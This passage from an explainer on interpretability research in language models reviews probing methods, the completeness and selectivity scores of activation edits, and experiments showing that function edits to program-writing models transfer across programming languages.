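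*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) found a much larger gap in real models. The researchers recorded hidden states while a model reasoned step by step, then inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They trained 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, two models and three layers per model, to predict from a state whether inserting it would produce the right answer. They then compared each probe's weights with its activation pattern, which measures how strongly each number in a state varies with the probe's score. The median cosine between them was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The activation pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the class means (median cosine 0.99), so the weights pointed well away from that difference too.

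A probe may also score well by detecting something other than the attribute. In these experiments, states from early in the reasoning were more likely to produce the right answer, so a probe could have relied on a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas checked this by training new probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the new probes averaged 0.55 in Llama and 0.53 in Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the originals. Position therefore explains only a small part of the original scores.

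Probes can also miss information that is present. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested whether the hidden state at the end of an arithmetic word problem still contained the last digit of a number in the problem. For one or more numbers in each of 77 problems, it used ten copies of the problem that differed only in that number's last digit. An ordinary probe, tested on problems left out of its training, identified the digit with 12 to 27% accuracy in four models, compared with 10% for guessing. A second probe, given the same states minus the mean of each set of ten copies, averaged 79 to 88% accuracy in three of the models and had at least 92% accuracy at every point tested in the fourth.

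Subtracting the mean removes everything the ten copies share, and concept-edit vectors rely on the same cancellation. The second probe also worked on unseen problems, so the digit's contribution to the state must be similar across problems, but it is very small compared with the differences between them. More data helped the ordinary probe only partly. With 45,249 training problems, it reached 52% at best in the largest model. A probe that finds no trace of an edit's new value may therefore be failing because the value's contribution is also small compared with the differences between contexts. The paired method can't replace an ordinary probe, because it needs all ten versions of a problem to read any one of them.

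Shalev Merin also found a value that was easy to read but had no effect at the position where it was read. Qwen2.5-7B completed sentences about the capital of the country in which a given city lies, without ever writing the country's name. At the last token of the prompt, a probe identified the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Replacing the model's whole state there with the state from a sentence about another country had no measurable effect on the answer, so an edit at that token would have changed the probe's reading but not the output. At an earlier position, replacing only the part of the state that encoded the country often changed the answer.

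### Completeness and selectivity

An edit should change the target attribute and leave other attributes alone. For example, an edit that changes a program's function should not change its language. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate score for each requirement. Completeness measures how fully the target attribute changes, and selectivity measures how little other attributes change.

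Both scores use validation probes, which researchers train separately from any probe that helps to construct the edit. Let p be the probabilities that such a probe assigns to an attribute's values. The total variation distance, TV, between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For an edit that is meant to change an attribute to a new value,

completeness = 1 − TV(p after the edit, certainty in the new value)

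This equals the probability that the probe assigns to the new value. For an attribute that should stay the same,

selectivity = 1 − TV(p after the edit, p before the edit) / m

where m is the largest change that was possible. For example, if the probe's probability for "plural" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the distance is 0.3, m is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.67. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, and one that overwrites the whole state may have perfect completeness. Canby and colleagues therefore combine the two in a reliability score, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either completeness C or selectivity S is low.

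Their test case was BERT, which fills gaps in text. In "the boy with the keys … the door", the verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The edit had to change the number of the subject without changing the number of the other noun. The two numbers often match in ordinary text, so a probe for one could rely partly on the other. To prevent this, Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on sentences selected to make the two independent. At the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength, they found:

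| Method | How it changes the state | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Pushes it across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

INLP is meant to erase the attribute, so after a fully complete edit the probe would assign equal probability to each value. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores badly because every sentence's subject is either singular or plural, so the probe was never trained on a comparable state. Transferred edits could have a similar problem, since adding a vector from another context to the recipient state may produce a state that no real input would.

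The methods based on nonlinear probes were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. A good result for simple addition at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that addition will work in the middle layers, where researchers make most edits.

The scores did correspond to behaviour. BERT originally preferred the correct verb form in 98.6% of sentences, but at most strengths AlterRep made it prefer the other form in nearly all of them. FGSM could do the same only at strengths beyond its most reliable setting, where it also disturbed the other noun more, which a test of the verb alone would have missed.

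In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They were concerned that a probe's boundary might not match the way the model uses an attribute, so they computed their edits without a probe. Their method changes the state in the direction that most increases the model's score for one word, such as "are", relative to another, such as "is". On Wikipedia sentences in Llama, its reliability was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep and 0.42 for FGSM.

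This avoids the mismatch with a probe but introduces another problem. Khorasani and colleagues normally edited the last layer, where the direction is just the difference between the output weights of the two words. Adding that vector makes "are" more likely even in a model with no representation of grammatical number. A validation probe also detected the change, with a completeness of 0.94, but neither result shows whether the edit made the model represent the subject as plural or only made a particular verb more likely.

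### Predictions and complete outputs

One remedy is to test several consequences of the attribute instead of a single word. After the edit, researchers can give the model a test text, called a probe sequence, and measure its prediction for the next token. The correct next token must differ between the possible values of the attribute. If an edit is meant to replace addition with multiplication, for example, the inputs 2 and 3 are a useful test because the answer should change from 5 to 6, whereas 2 and 2 give 4 either way. Using several sequences makes it harder for an edit to pass just by making one token more likely. The sequences should also be short, because the model may infer the attribute from the sequence itself.

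Christensen and colleagues used this method in a small model trained on artificial data. Their test for success covered both the attribute they edited and the one that had to stay the same. Because they had generated the data, they knew the correct probability of every next token and could compare the model's predictions with it. The correct probabilities are unknown for ordinary text, but the model's predictions for an input that really has the new attribute can take their place. Comparing probabilities also reveals partial success. An edit that raises the right token's probability from 1% to 30% has had some effect, even if another token is still the most likely.

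A complete output is a stricter test. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments with large models, a generated program counted as a success only if it passed six unit tests, which run the code and check its results, and also showed the edited attribute. A program is many tokens long, so an edit that favours a single word will not pass. The tests are also independent of the vectors, because they were not fitted to hidden states.

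A program with one misplaced bracket can fail its unit tests even if the edit changed the function correctly. A program can also fail because the task is too hard for the model, so Christensen and colleagues used only tasks that each model could solve from the same stored keys and values without an edit. In most of these experiments, they also blocked the model's access to the original task description while it wrote the program, because the model could otherwise have used the description instead of the edit. Most attributes have no equivalent of a unit test, so researchers have to rely on a judge model or human readers, as Wang and colleagues did for their word edits.

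### Controls for a transfer claim

Whichever measure researchers use, they first need to compare the edit's success rate with that of the unedited recipient, which may already produce the target output some of the time. Christensen and colleagues never used Python prompts as recipients, because every model they tested writes Python by default and would have passed too easily.

A matched random control is a random vector of the same length as the edit, added in the same place. It shows how much of the effect comes from merely disturbing the state. The control matters most when there are only two possible answers, because a disturbance that makes the model guess will produce the target half the time. In a large model, though, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any direction that matters, so an edit can easily beat it. In one of Shalev Merin's tests, replacing the part of the state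 that encoded an intermediate result changed the answer in 4% of pairs of problems, compared with 0.3% for a random part. Despite this large ratio, Shalev Merin left open whether the model used that result.

The score expected by chance can be higher than it seems. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested a probe on pairs of inputs with opposite correct answers, and first assumed a 25% chance of getting both right by guessing. But a probe that always gives the two inputs opposite answers, in random order, gets both right half the time. Sion found this in simulations and switched to scoring each answer separately.

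A wrong-value edit is a stricter control than a random vector. Researchers compute it in the same way as the real edit but aim it at a different value. For example, if the real edit is meant to change addition into multiplication, a wrong-value edit might be meant to make the model return the maximum. If the wrong-value edit produces multiplication just as often as the real one, the real edit's success doesn't depend on its being aimed at multiplication. Perhaps any vector computed this way disrupts the original task, and the model then defaults to multiplication.

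An edit may have the right effect by changing something other than the intended concept. Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of two-step arithmetic problems and replaced the part of its state that seemed to encode the first step's result with the same part from the other problem. In 30% of pairs, the model then wrote the other problem's first-step result. But that part of the state overlapped with the encoding of a digit copied from the question, and removing the overlap reduced the figure to 2%. A wrong-value edit might not have revealed this, because a different result usually comes with different digits.

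A same-context edit helps show whether an edit failed because it didn't transfer or because the method didn't work. Suppose an edit from other contexts succeeds in 20% of trials. If a same-context edit succeeds in 90%, the difference is probably due to context. If the same-context edit also succeeds in only 20%, the problem may be the layer, the strength or the choice of donors, and the result is little evidence about context. Christensen and colleagues point out that the same-context edit is not an upper limit. An edit averaged over nine other languages can do better than one from the recipient's language alone, for instance because it contains less noise.

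To find the ceiling, researchers give the recipient its own true target state, or the difference between that state and its current one. This uses no estimate from donors, so a low ceiling means that the chosen place in the model does not control the output, or that the model cannot do the task. In Shalev Merin's sentences about capitals, replacing the whole state at the earlier position changed the answer to the other country's capital in 85% of pairs. Replacing only the part that encoded the country did so 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part, which is close to the ceiling. A transferred edit that succeeds in 40% of trials is near the best possible result if the ceiling is 45%, but achieves less than half of what is possible if the ceiling is 95%.

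## Do edits transfer in a small model trained on known data?

Edits transferred almost perfectly in the small model that Christensen and colleagues trained on artificial sequences with known probabilities. Vectors from other contexts changed the rule behind the model's predictions, the artificial "language" of those predictions, or both at once. A second model predicted the sequences about equally well but failed the same tests.

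### Three functions in eight languages

Each sequence has one of three "functions" and one of eight "languages", both picked independently at random and fixed for the whole sequence. The function produces a string of symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and the language determines which tokens stand for the symbols. This imitates programming, where the same computation can be written in Python or Rust.

Every function can produce any string of symbols, and the functions differ only in how likely each string is, so a string can make a function unlikely but never rule it out. "Sum modulo three" produces symbols in groups of three, in which the first two are random and the third is usually their sum, minus 3 if the sum is 3 or more. For example, it usually produces 1 after 2 and 2. "No-repeat" produces the same symbol twice in a row only 5% of the time. "Mess3" drifts among three hidden conditions, each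 of which makes a different symbol most likely, so it repeats symbols slightly more often than chance.

Every symbol has a shared token, which all the languages use 80% of the time, and a private token in each language for the other 20%. The process also emits "returns", which send the function back to its starting condition and usually come right after a 0 followed by a 1. It also emits runs of blank tokens, which leave the function where it was and carry no information about the function or the language. The vocabulary has 37 tokens.

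### A description, four blanks and a mask

A test prompt consists of a 36-token description and four blanks. The description is an ordinary stretch of a sequence, with no instructions. Its statistics reveal the function, and its private tokens reveal the language. To avoid ambiguous recipients, Christensen and colleagues used only descriptions that would make an ideal observer at least 95% sure of the function. The ideal observer knows the rules of the process and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

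They also wrote descriptions that left out an attribute. They hid the language by using only shared tokens. They hid the function by choosing each symbol to keep the ideal observer's beliefs as close as possible to one third for each function.

After the model had read the whole prompt, they blocked its attention to the description. The model kept the keys and values it had computed at the four blanks while the description was still visible. Anything specific to the prompt now had to come from the blanks, which make up the suffix state in this experiment.

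The edits came from 256 prompts for each combination of function and language, including combinations with a missing attribute. Writing Z̄ for the mean suffix state of such a set of prompts, the edit that changes function f to f∗ is

edit(f → f∗) = the average, over donor languages c′, of [Z̄(f∗, c′) − Z̄(f, c′)]

A leave-one-context-out edit uses the seven languages other than the recipient's as donors. A language edit works the same way, but is averaged over the two functions other than the recipient's.

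### Transport, installation and composition

Transport replaces one value with another. Installation supplies a value that the recipient's description left out, and composition supplies two at once. With a question mark for a missing value, the three predictions are:

transport: Z(f, c) + edit(f → f∗) ≈ Z(f∗, c)

installation: Z(?, c) + edit(? → f∗) ≈ Z(f∗, c)

composition: Z(?, ?) + edit(? → f∗) + edit(? → c∗) ≈ Z(f∗, c∗)

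The researchers also ran transport and installation for languages. A prompt with a missing attribute still produces its own state, so Z(?, c) is measured like any other state.

Composition is the most demanding test because none of the donors had the target combination of function f∗ and language c∗. The function edit comes from languages other than c∗, and the language edit comes from functions other than f∗. If the model stored something specific to that combination, the sum of the two edits would lack it.

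### Probe sequences and what they give away

The test for language adds up the probability that the model gives to each language's private tokens immediately after the last blank. The edit passes if the target language has the largest total and the other seven together have less than 0.05. The second condition is easy to meet, because under the rules of the process all private tokens together should receive only 0.025 at that point. In practice, the edit passes if the target has the largest of the eight totals, which would happen one time in eight by chance.

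No single token identifies the function, so Christensen and colleagues appended short probe sequences made of shared tokens. Each probe begins with a return, which puts every function in its starting condition, so the correct prediction depends only on the function and the symbols in the probe.

| Target function | Probe sequence | The edit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sum modulo three | return, a, b | the correct sum has a probability above 0.5 |
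| No-repeat | return, a | another a has a probability below 0.15 |
| Mess3 | return, a, a, a | the predictions are closer to those of Mess3 than to those of either other function |

Here a and b are random symbols, and the probabilities cover only the three symbols, not blanks or returns. An edit had to pass the language test and three randomly drawn probe sequences.

A probe sequence is also evidence about the function. Suppose the ideal observer never sees the description, considers the three functions equally likely, and then reads a return followed by 1, 1, 1. No-repeat would rarely produce this sequence, and sum modulo three would usually have put a 2 in third place. Mess3 is therefore by far the most likely function, so the observer predicts as Mess3 would and passes. It fails on 0, 0, 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 and the zeros fit sum modulo three even better than they fit Mess3. The observer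 thus passes on two of the three possible probe sequences, and its chance of passing three in a row is (2/3)³, or about 0.30.

For sum modulo three, the observer passes with seven of the nine possible pairs of symbols, so the same calculation gives it a chance of (7/9)³, or about 0.47. For no-repeat it always fails, because a single symbol is equally likely under all three functions. The average is 0.26, the reference score that Christensen and colleagues report. For composition, the observer also has to guess the language, which lowers the reference to 0.032. A model can score below these references if it is confident of the wrong function.

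Christensen and colleagues also estimated the model's belief directly, to separate the edit's contribution from the evidence in the probe sequence. They could do this because a model that is already certain of the function assigns different probabilities to the probe symbols than an uncertain one does. After a return, for example, the probability of two 1s in a row is 1.7% under no-repeat, but 8.6% for an observer who considers all three functions equally likely. They multiplied the model's next-symbol probabilities to get a probability for each short continuation, then found the mixture of the three functions that came closest to these numbers. The target function's share of the mixture is the estimated belief, which is 1 for a model certain of the target, 1/3 for an uninformed one and 0 for one certain of a wrong function.

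### Similar predictions, different results

Each layer of the windowed model could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, while the full-attention model could attend to the whole sequence. Both had hidden states of 64 numbers, and Christensen and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starts. Both models predicted the next token nearly as well as possible. Their average loss, which measures prediction error, exceeded the ideal observer's by 0.00076 nats in the windowed model and 0.00084 nats in the full-attention model.

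With leave-one-context-out edits, the windowed model passed composition in 99% of trials and the full-attention model in 9%. The estimated beliefs in the target function show the same contrast:

| | Transport | Installation | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windowed, leave-one-context-out edit | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Windowed, same-context edit | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Windowed, no edit | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
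| Windowed, matched random control | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Full attention, leave-one-context-out edit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Full attention, no edit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the windowed model, edits from other contexts did as well as same-context edits, so any interaction between function and language in the blanks was too small to matter. The transported edits also overrode the original function, even though the model had given it a probability close to 1 before the edit.

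The full-attention model could hardly have passed, because it scored only 8% even when the researchers gave it the correct target prompt and then blocked its attention to the description. The edit reached this score, which is a ceiling in the sense of the previous section. The blanks contained no measurable information about the function, so subtracting one set of blanks from another could not produce a useful function edit. The scores of 8% and 9% are still above the reference of 3.2%, which suggests that the blanks retained a little information about the language.

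The likely reason is that the full-attention model didn't have to copy the description into the blanks, because it could normally attend to the description directly. The windowed model loses direct access to a token after seven steps, so it has to pass the information forward from layer to layer. The full-attention model may well have a reusable representation of the function too. It could be stored at the description's positions or assembled only when the model computes the next token. In either case, edits to the blanks would have missed it. Christensen and colleagues also saw edits largely fail in a large code model, Mistral-Small-3.2, at a place where the edits worked in other models.

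The comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention window, because the windowed model also had eight layers and the other had four. A further test ruled out that the result depends on blocking attention artificially. With sixteen blanks instead of four, the windowed model could not attend to the description even without the artificial block, and its edits worked as before.

### Why sharing saves dimensions

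The windowed model's scores are what we would expect if it kept a single record of the function, shared between languages. A model could also predict these sequences by keeping a separate record for each language, but then edits would not transfer, because an edit from language A would change the record for A, while a recipient in language B would depend on the record for B.

Christensen and colleagues argue that training favours a single record because it needs fewer dimensions, meaning independent directions in which hidden states can vary. The argument builds on *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a process has two hidden parts, each in one of two conditions. A full table of beliefs has four probabilities, three of which can vary freely because they add up to 1. If the parts are independent given the tokens so far, two numbers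 are enough, one for each part. For example, if the first part has a 0.7 probability of being in a given condition and the second has a 0.6 probability, the probability of both is 0.42. For N parts with d conditions each, the full table needs dᴺ − 1 dimensions, while the separate beliefs need only N(d − 1).

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers (the standard design for language models) on sequences from five such parts, with d = 3. The full table would have 242 dimensions, and the separate beliefs would have 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, whereas the full table would have needed 135. Models with up to 480 numbers per hidden state, enough for the full table, also tended to represent the separate beliefs instead.

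They then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are random, so its beliefs about the different parts become correlated, and the separate beliefs no longer contain all the information useful for prediction. At every noise level, the models still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, though with heavier noise they later used more. So the models first learned to represent the beliefs separately, even when this made their predictions worse.

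When data comes from many sources, the active source is also uncertain. In *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai trained a transformer on sequences that each came from one of two sources. A linear map from its hidden states recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about which source was active and the source's current condition. The R² was 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network.

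Christensen and colleagues combine these ideas. Suppose that K sources share a mechanism that takes s dimensions, and that each also has u dimensions of its own. Then

separate copies: K(s + u) dimensions

one shared copy: s + Ku dimensions

In their example, K is 20, s is 10 and u is 5, so separate copies need 300 dimensions and a shared copy needs 110. For the process with three functions and eight languages, they estimate that separate copies need about 200 dimensions and a shared copy needs about 20.

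These last two figures also limit what the experiment can show. Hidden states of 64 numbers cannot have 200 independent directions, so the small model could hardly avoid sharing directions. The result does not show that a model with room for separate copies would also share them, although the wider models of Shai and colleagues suggest that it might. The process is also unusually favourable to transfer because its functions and languages are independent by design, so an ideal observer's belief about the pair is always the product of its beliefs about each. Real programming languages, by contrast, favour some ways of writing a program over others. Christensen and colleagues say that the experiment does not establish that the same structure in real data produces the shared representations they found in large models.

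### The same unit in different positions

In this process, one function and one language apply to the whole sequence. But most texts contain several units of the same kind, and their arrangement matters. A plain sum of concept vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same state. Such a sum also cannot explain a small network trained to reverse sequences, such as 2, 1, 7 into 7, 1, 2, an example from *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026).

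One solution is the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. Each unit, or filler, has a vector, and so does each position, or role. Multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other gives a table for the pair, and the tables for all pairs are then added together. Suppose that "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1):

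| | "cats chase dogs" | "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject row | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Object row | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

Changing the subject from "cats" to "dogs" adds (2, −1) to the first row whatever the object is, so this edit transfers between sentences with different objects. It does not turn "cats" into "dogs" in the object position, because that change has to go into the second row. The difference between the two fillers is the same in both positions, and multiplying it by the vector for either role gives the right edit for that position. In real networks, role vectors need not be at right angles, so an edit from one position may work partly in another.

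McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks have this structure. They started with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. For each network, they fitted one vector per letter, one per position and a final linear map to approximate the network's internal vectors as closely as possible. They then replaced the internal vectors with these approximations. When they counted positions from both ends of the list, the networks still produced the whole correct output at least 97% of the time on average for every combination of task and network type. A fit that ignored order did badly.

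The fitted vectors also worked as edits. To replace a letter, the researchers subtracted the old letter's fitted contribution at its position and added the new one's. In the small networks whose internal state is a single vector, this changed the output correctly almost every time. They also made 31 kinds of edit in OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20b as it did arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks, with an average success rate of 90%. For example, changing the 3 to an 8 in "−2 + 3 * −4" should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 98% of the time. Changing only the hidden states at a unit's own token worked almost as well as changing all the later ones too when the edit replaced the unit, but much worse when the edit moved it to a new position. Information about structure is evidently spread over more of the text than information about which word is present.

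These edits come from a fitted equation rather than from subtracting recorded states, but McCoy and colleagues also ran a counterpart to the leave-one-context-out test. They withheld some pairs of letter and position from the fit, such as C in third place, and then used the fit to rebuild lists that contained them. If a network stored "C in third place" as a separate unit, the fit could at best place the letters whose pairs it had included, and the rest would be left to chance. Three letters can be arranged in six ways, so with three withheld pairs, chance would succeed one time in six. The fits did clearly better than this in every case except the transformer trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS doing arithmetic. In the other cases, the vector fitted for a letter in some positions also worked in positions where that letter had been withheld.

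*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) provides similar evidence for board games. A probe with one vector for each colour and one for each square could reconstruct the board position from a model's hidden states. This shows that the information can be read in a shared form, which is weaker evidence than a successful edit.

The structure in large models is only approximate. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's hidden state at the closing full stop. The network reproduced 71% of the sentences exactly from real hidden states in the middle layer, but 96% from the fitted versions, which contain only the role-and-filler structure. The rest of the real state must therefore have interfered with the reconstruction.

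None of these experiments shows that a network can handle a combination that was absent from its training data. McCoy and colleagues withheld pairs from their own fit but not from the networks' training, and Christensen and colleagues trained their models on every function in every language. Networks often fail on new combinations. In earlier work by Kim and Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it appeared as the object.

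## Do edits to a program's function transfer between programming languages?

Edits to a program's function transfer between programming languages in several large language models, at least for simple functions. Christensen and colleagues' synthetic model had only 37 tokens and three functions, but they ran the same tests on models that write real programs. A vector that changes "sum of digits" to "product of digits", computed from prompts in other programming languages, made these models write working programs for the product. Transfer was less reliable when the wording or the underlying function also changed, and it largely failed in a model that seems to store the task somewhere else.

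### Earlier edits to code models

A year earlier, Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, transferred steering vectors between Python and TypeScript. The models had to fill in a missing type annotation, which specifies what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or text. Lucchetti and Guha took programs that a model annotated correctly and edited them without changing what they do, for example by renaming the variable "config" to "__tmp0", until the model got the type wrong. They computed each steering vector as the difference between the last-token hidden states for the original and edited programs, averaged over hundreds of pairs.

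The model had got every TypeScript program in the test set wrong, and adding this vector at five neighbouring layers corrected 50 to 60% of them. In all five models, vectors from TypeScript worked nearly as well on Python as Python's own did, and vice versa. But the pairs covered many different types, so the vector could not have specified which type to write. The models evidently use some of the same process to predict types in both languages, but the experiment doesn't show that they use the same representation of each type.

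Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, edited the programming language itself. They computed vectors for five pairs of alternatives, such as Python and C++, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When a prompt named neither alternative, the vectors shifted the output substantially towards the target, and they often did so even when the prompt asked for the other alternative. Steering towards common choices was easier than steering towards rare ones. A judge model identified the language or library each program used but did not run the code, so a broken C++ program could count as a success.

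### Finding a state to edit

To edit the function a program computes, Christensen and colleagues first needed a place where the model stores the task. They ended every prompt with the same instruction about the format of the answer. The keys and values at the words of this instruction make up the suffix state, like those at the blanks in the synthetic model. To test whether the model could write the program from this state alone, they again blocked attention to the description once the model had read the whole prompt.

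They screened 26 instruction-tuned models on 31 tasks in each of ten languages (310 problems). The tasks ranged from adding up a number's digits to finding the next prime whose digit sum is also prime. Three were invented so that a model could not rely on memory alone. One of these requires processing the digits from left to right and switching to a different rule at each zero. A program had to pass all six unit tests.

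The strongest coding models kept much of their performance without access to the description. Many of them combine ordinary attention with layers that attend only to nearby text or compress earlier text into a running memory. Such layers would make a model more likely to carry information about the task forward, as the limited attention window seemed to do in the synthetic model. But these models are also newer and better trained, so the screen can't isolate the effect of their design. Instruction tuning may matter too, because the versions without it lost more performance when they could no longer attend to the description.

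The suffix state does not hold everything in the description. The researchers took a request for a digit sum and added as many as ten further instructions, such as what to name intermediate variables. Gemma-4-31B needed a longer suffix to retain these instructions, and it was more likely to lose those that had little to do with the computation. It followed all of them when the description was visible.

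Christensen and colleagues chose the three best models in the screen for the edits: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. They added RWKV7-13.3B, a recurrent network that carries everything it has read in a state of fixed size. That state is clearly the place to edit, because the model has no other access to the earlier text. Their control was Pythia-6.9b, an older model with little training on code. Because they chose the models this way, the experiments test whether edits transfer where a usable suffix state exists, not how many models have one.

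### From the sum of digits to their product

The main tests used four functions of a whole number's digits:

| Function | Result for 234 | Starting value | Step for each digit d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of digits | 9 | 0 | add d |
| Product of digits | 24 | 1 | multiply by d |
| Number of even digits | 2 | 0 | add 1 if d is even |
| Sum of squared digits | 29 | 0 | add d × d |

Suppose that the recipient is a prompt asking for the sum of digits in Java. The researchers take prompts for the sum and for the product in the nine other languages: Python, JavaScript, C, C++, Ruby, Go, Rust, OCaml and Haskell. The edit is

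edit(sum → product) = the average, over the nine donor languages c′, of [Z̄(product, c′) − Z̄(sum, c′)]

They add it once to the suffix state that the Java prompt produced:

Z(sum, Java) + edit(sum → product) ≈ Z(product, Java)

They then block attention to the words that name the function and let the model write. In Qwen, they also edit the running memory, because blocking attention does not remove information from the description that is already stored there.

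To pass the unit tests, the program needs several coordinated changes. If the edit only made the model replace addition with multiplication, the program would still start from 0 and return 0 for every input. To return 24 for 234, the program also has to start from 1, and the model has to write it in valid Java even though none of the donor prompts were requests for Java.

Christensen and colleagues found that function and language edits from other contexts generally achieved most of the effect of same-context edits. Combining the two also worked well. For example, when the prompt specified neither function nor language, two separate edits could produce a Haskell program that multiplies a number's digits. Edits for strategy, the choice between iteration (a loop) and recursion (a function that calls itself), also changed how the model wrote a program. Supplying function, language and strategy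 all at once was much harder.

Each condition without a strategy edit had 36 trials, one for each of the four functions in each of the nine languages other than Python. Conditions with a strategy edit had 72. An observed success rate of 80% in 36 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 90%, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate loss from using other languages as donors. All four functions also go through the digits and update a running result, so an edit can leave most of the program's structure unchanged. Success here does not show that an edit could change that structure, for example by turning a digit sum into a graph search.

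The edits did not produce the same effects in Pythia, so they do not work in every language model. This is weaker evidence about how Pythia represents programs, because a model that is poor at coding may fail the unit tests even when its state is right. However, a separate comparison of the states for 20 programs in every language does suggest that Pythia represents programs differently from the capable models. In the middle layers of the capable models, function explained more of the variation than language did, whereas in Pythia language explained more at every layer.

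### How close an edit has to come

A program either passes its tests or doesn't, while an edit can miss its target by any amount. To see how the two are related, Christensen and colleagues moved Gemma-4-31B's state in a straight line from one function to another in the same context:

Z(f) + α × [Z(f∗) − Z(f)]

This is the state for the original function at α = 0 and for the target function at α = 1. Between these values, the output switched sharply from one function to the other, with fewer valid programs near the switch.

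If the switch happened halfway, an edit that covered only 60% of the distance could still produce a perfect program. A pass therefore shows that the edit crossed the boundary, but function and language could still interact substantially. Linzen's word analogies had the opposite problem, because an offset that covered less than half the distance left the nearest word unchanged.

The main tests used α = 1. Results were fairly robust to other strengths, but success fell at the extremes. Programs stayed valid after much larger steps towards the other function than in the reverse direction or a random one. Rahman and colleagues saw a similar limit when they steered CodeGemma-7B between two plotting libraries. Raising the strength from 1 to 4.5 made the model use the target library more often, but beyond a moderate strength its programs became repetitive or incomplete.

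### Changing the wording

In the main tests, donors and recipients described each function in exactly the same words, and only the programming language differed. An edit could therefore have worked even if it contained something specific to those words.

Christensen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with paraphrases. In one version, they averaged each donor over four wordings, including the recipient's. In the other three versions, none of the donors used the recipient's wording. Most edits still worked, but the success rate dropped noticeably, especially for same-context edits.

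This is probably because a same-context edit averages over fewer prompts, so the details of any one sentence affect it more. The two kinds of edit therefore differ in the number of prompts averaged as well as in context.

### Moving "square it" to another function

A harder test is whether a model represents a change to a function separately from the function it changes. In Gemma-4-31B, Christensen and colleagues subtracted the state for "sum of digits" from the state for "square of the sum of digits". Adding this difference to the states for the product and the maximum of the digits could produce the squared product and the squared maximum, but only at intermediate strengths. A random vector of the same length did not have this effect.

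They then extended the test to five functions (sum, product, maximum, minimum and alternating sum) and four modifiers: squaring the result, squaring each digit first, adding one to the result, and doubling it. Writing M[f] for the modified function and w for the wording, the edit was

edit(M) = the average, over donors (f, c, w), of [Z(M[f], c, w) − Z(f, c, w)]

Every donor prompt differed from the recipient in function, programming language and wording. For example, the edit to square a product of digits in Rust could use prompts for "sum" in Go and "maximum" in Ruby, each with and without squaring. The researchers used Python and JavaScript to choose settings such as the edit's strength, then reused those settings for the other languages.

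| Model | Correct programs out of 160 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV7-13.3B | 111 | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 | 55% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 71 | 44% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 48 | 30% |

Random vectors, edits for the wrong modifier and unedited recipients never produced the target function, so even a score of 30% is good evidence that something transfers. Averaging over donors worked better than using a single donor in every model. But three parts of the context changed at once, so it's unclear from the scores which change caused the failures. Some failures may also be due to a poor choice of layer or strength.

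In 48 of RWKV's 49 misses, the program visibly contained the modifier but applied it incorrectly, and in none did the model write the unmodified function. The edit thus had a recognisable effect in 159 of 160 trials. A modifier can easily end up in the wrong place in a program. For 234, adding one to the sum of the digits gives 10, while adding one to every digit before summing gives 12. For the maximum digit, both versions give 5. An edit that puts the addition in slightly the wrong place would therefore pass with some functions and fail with others. Christensen and colleagues also suspect that the modifier's place in the program matters.

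The transformers' misses were less uniform. This may be because a transformer can still use what it stored at earlier positions, which the edit doesn't change, while RWKV has only the edited state.

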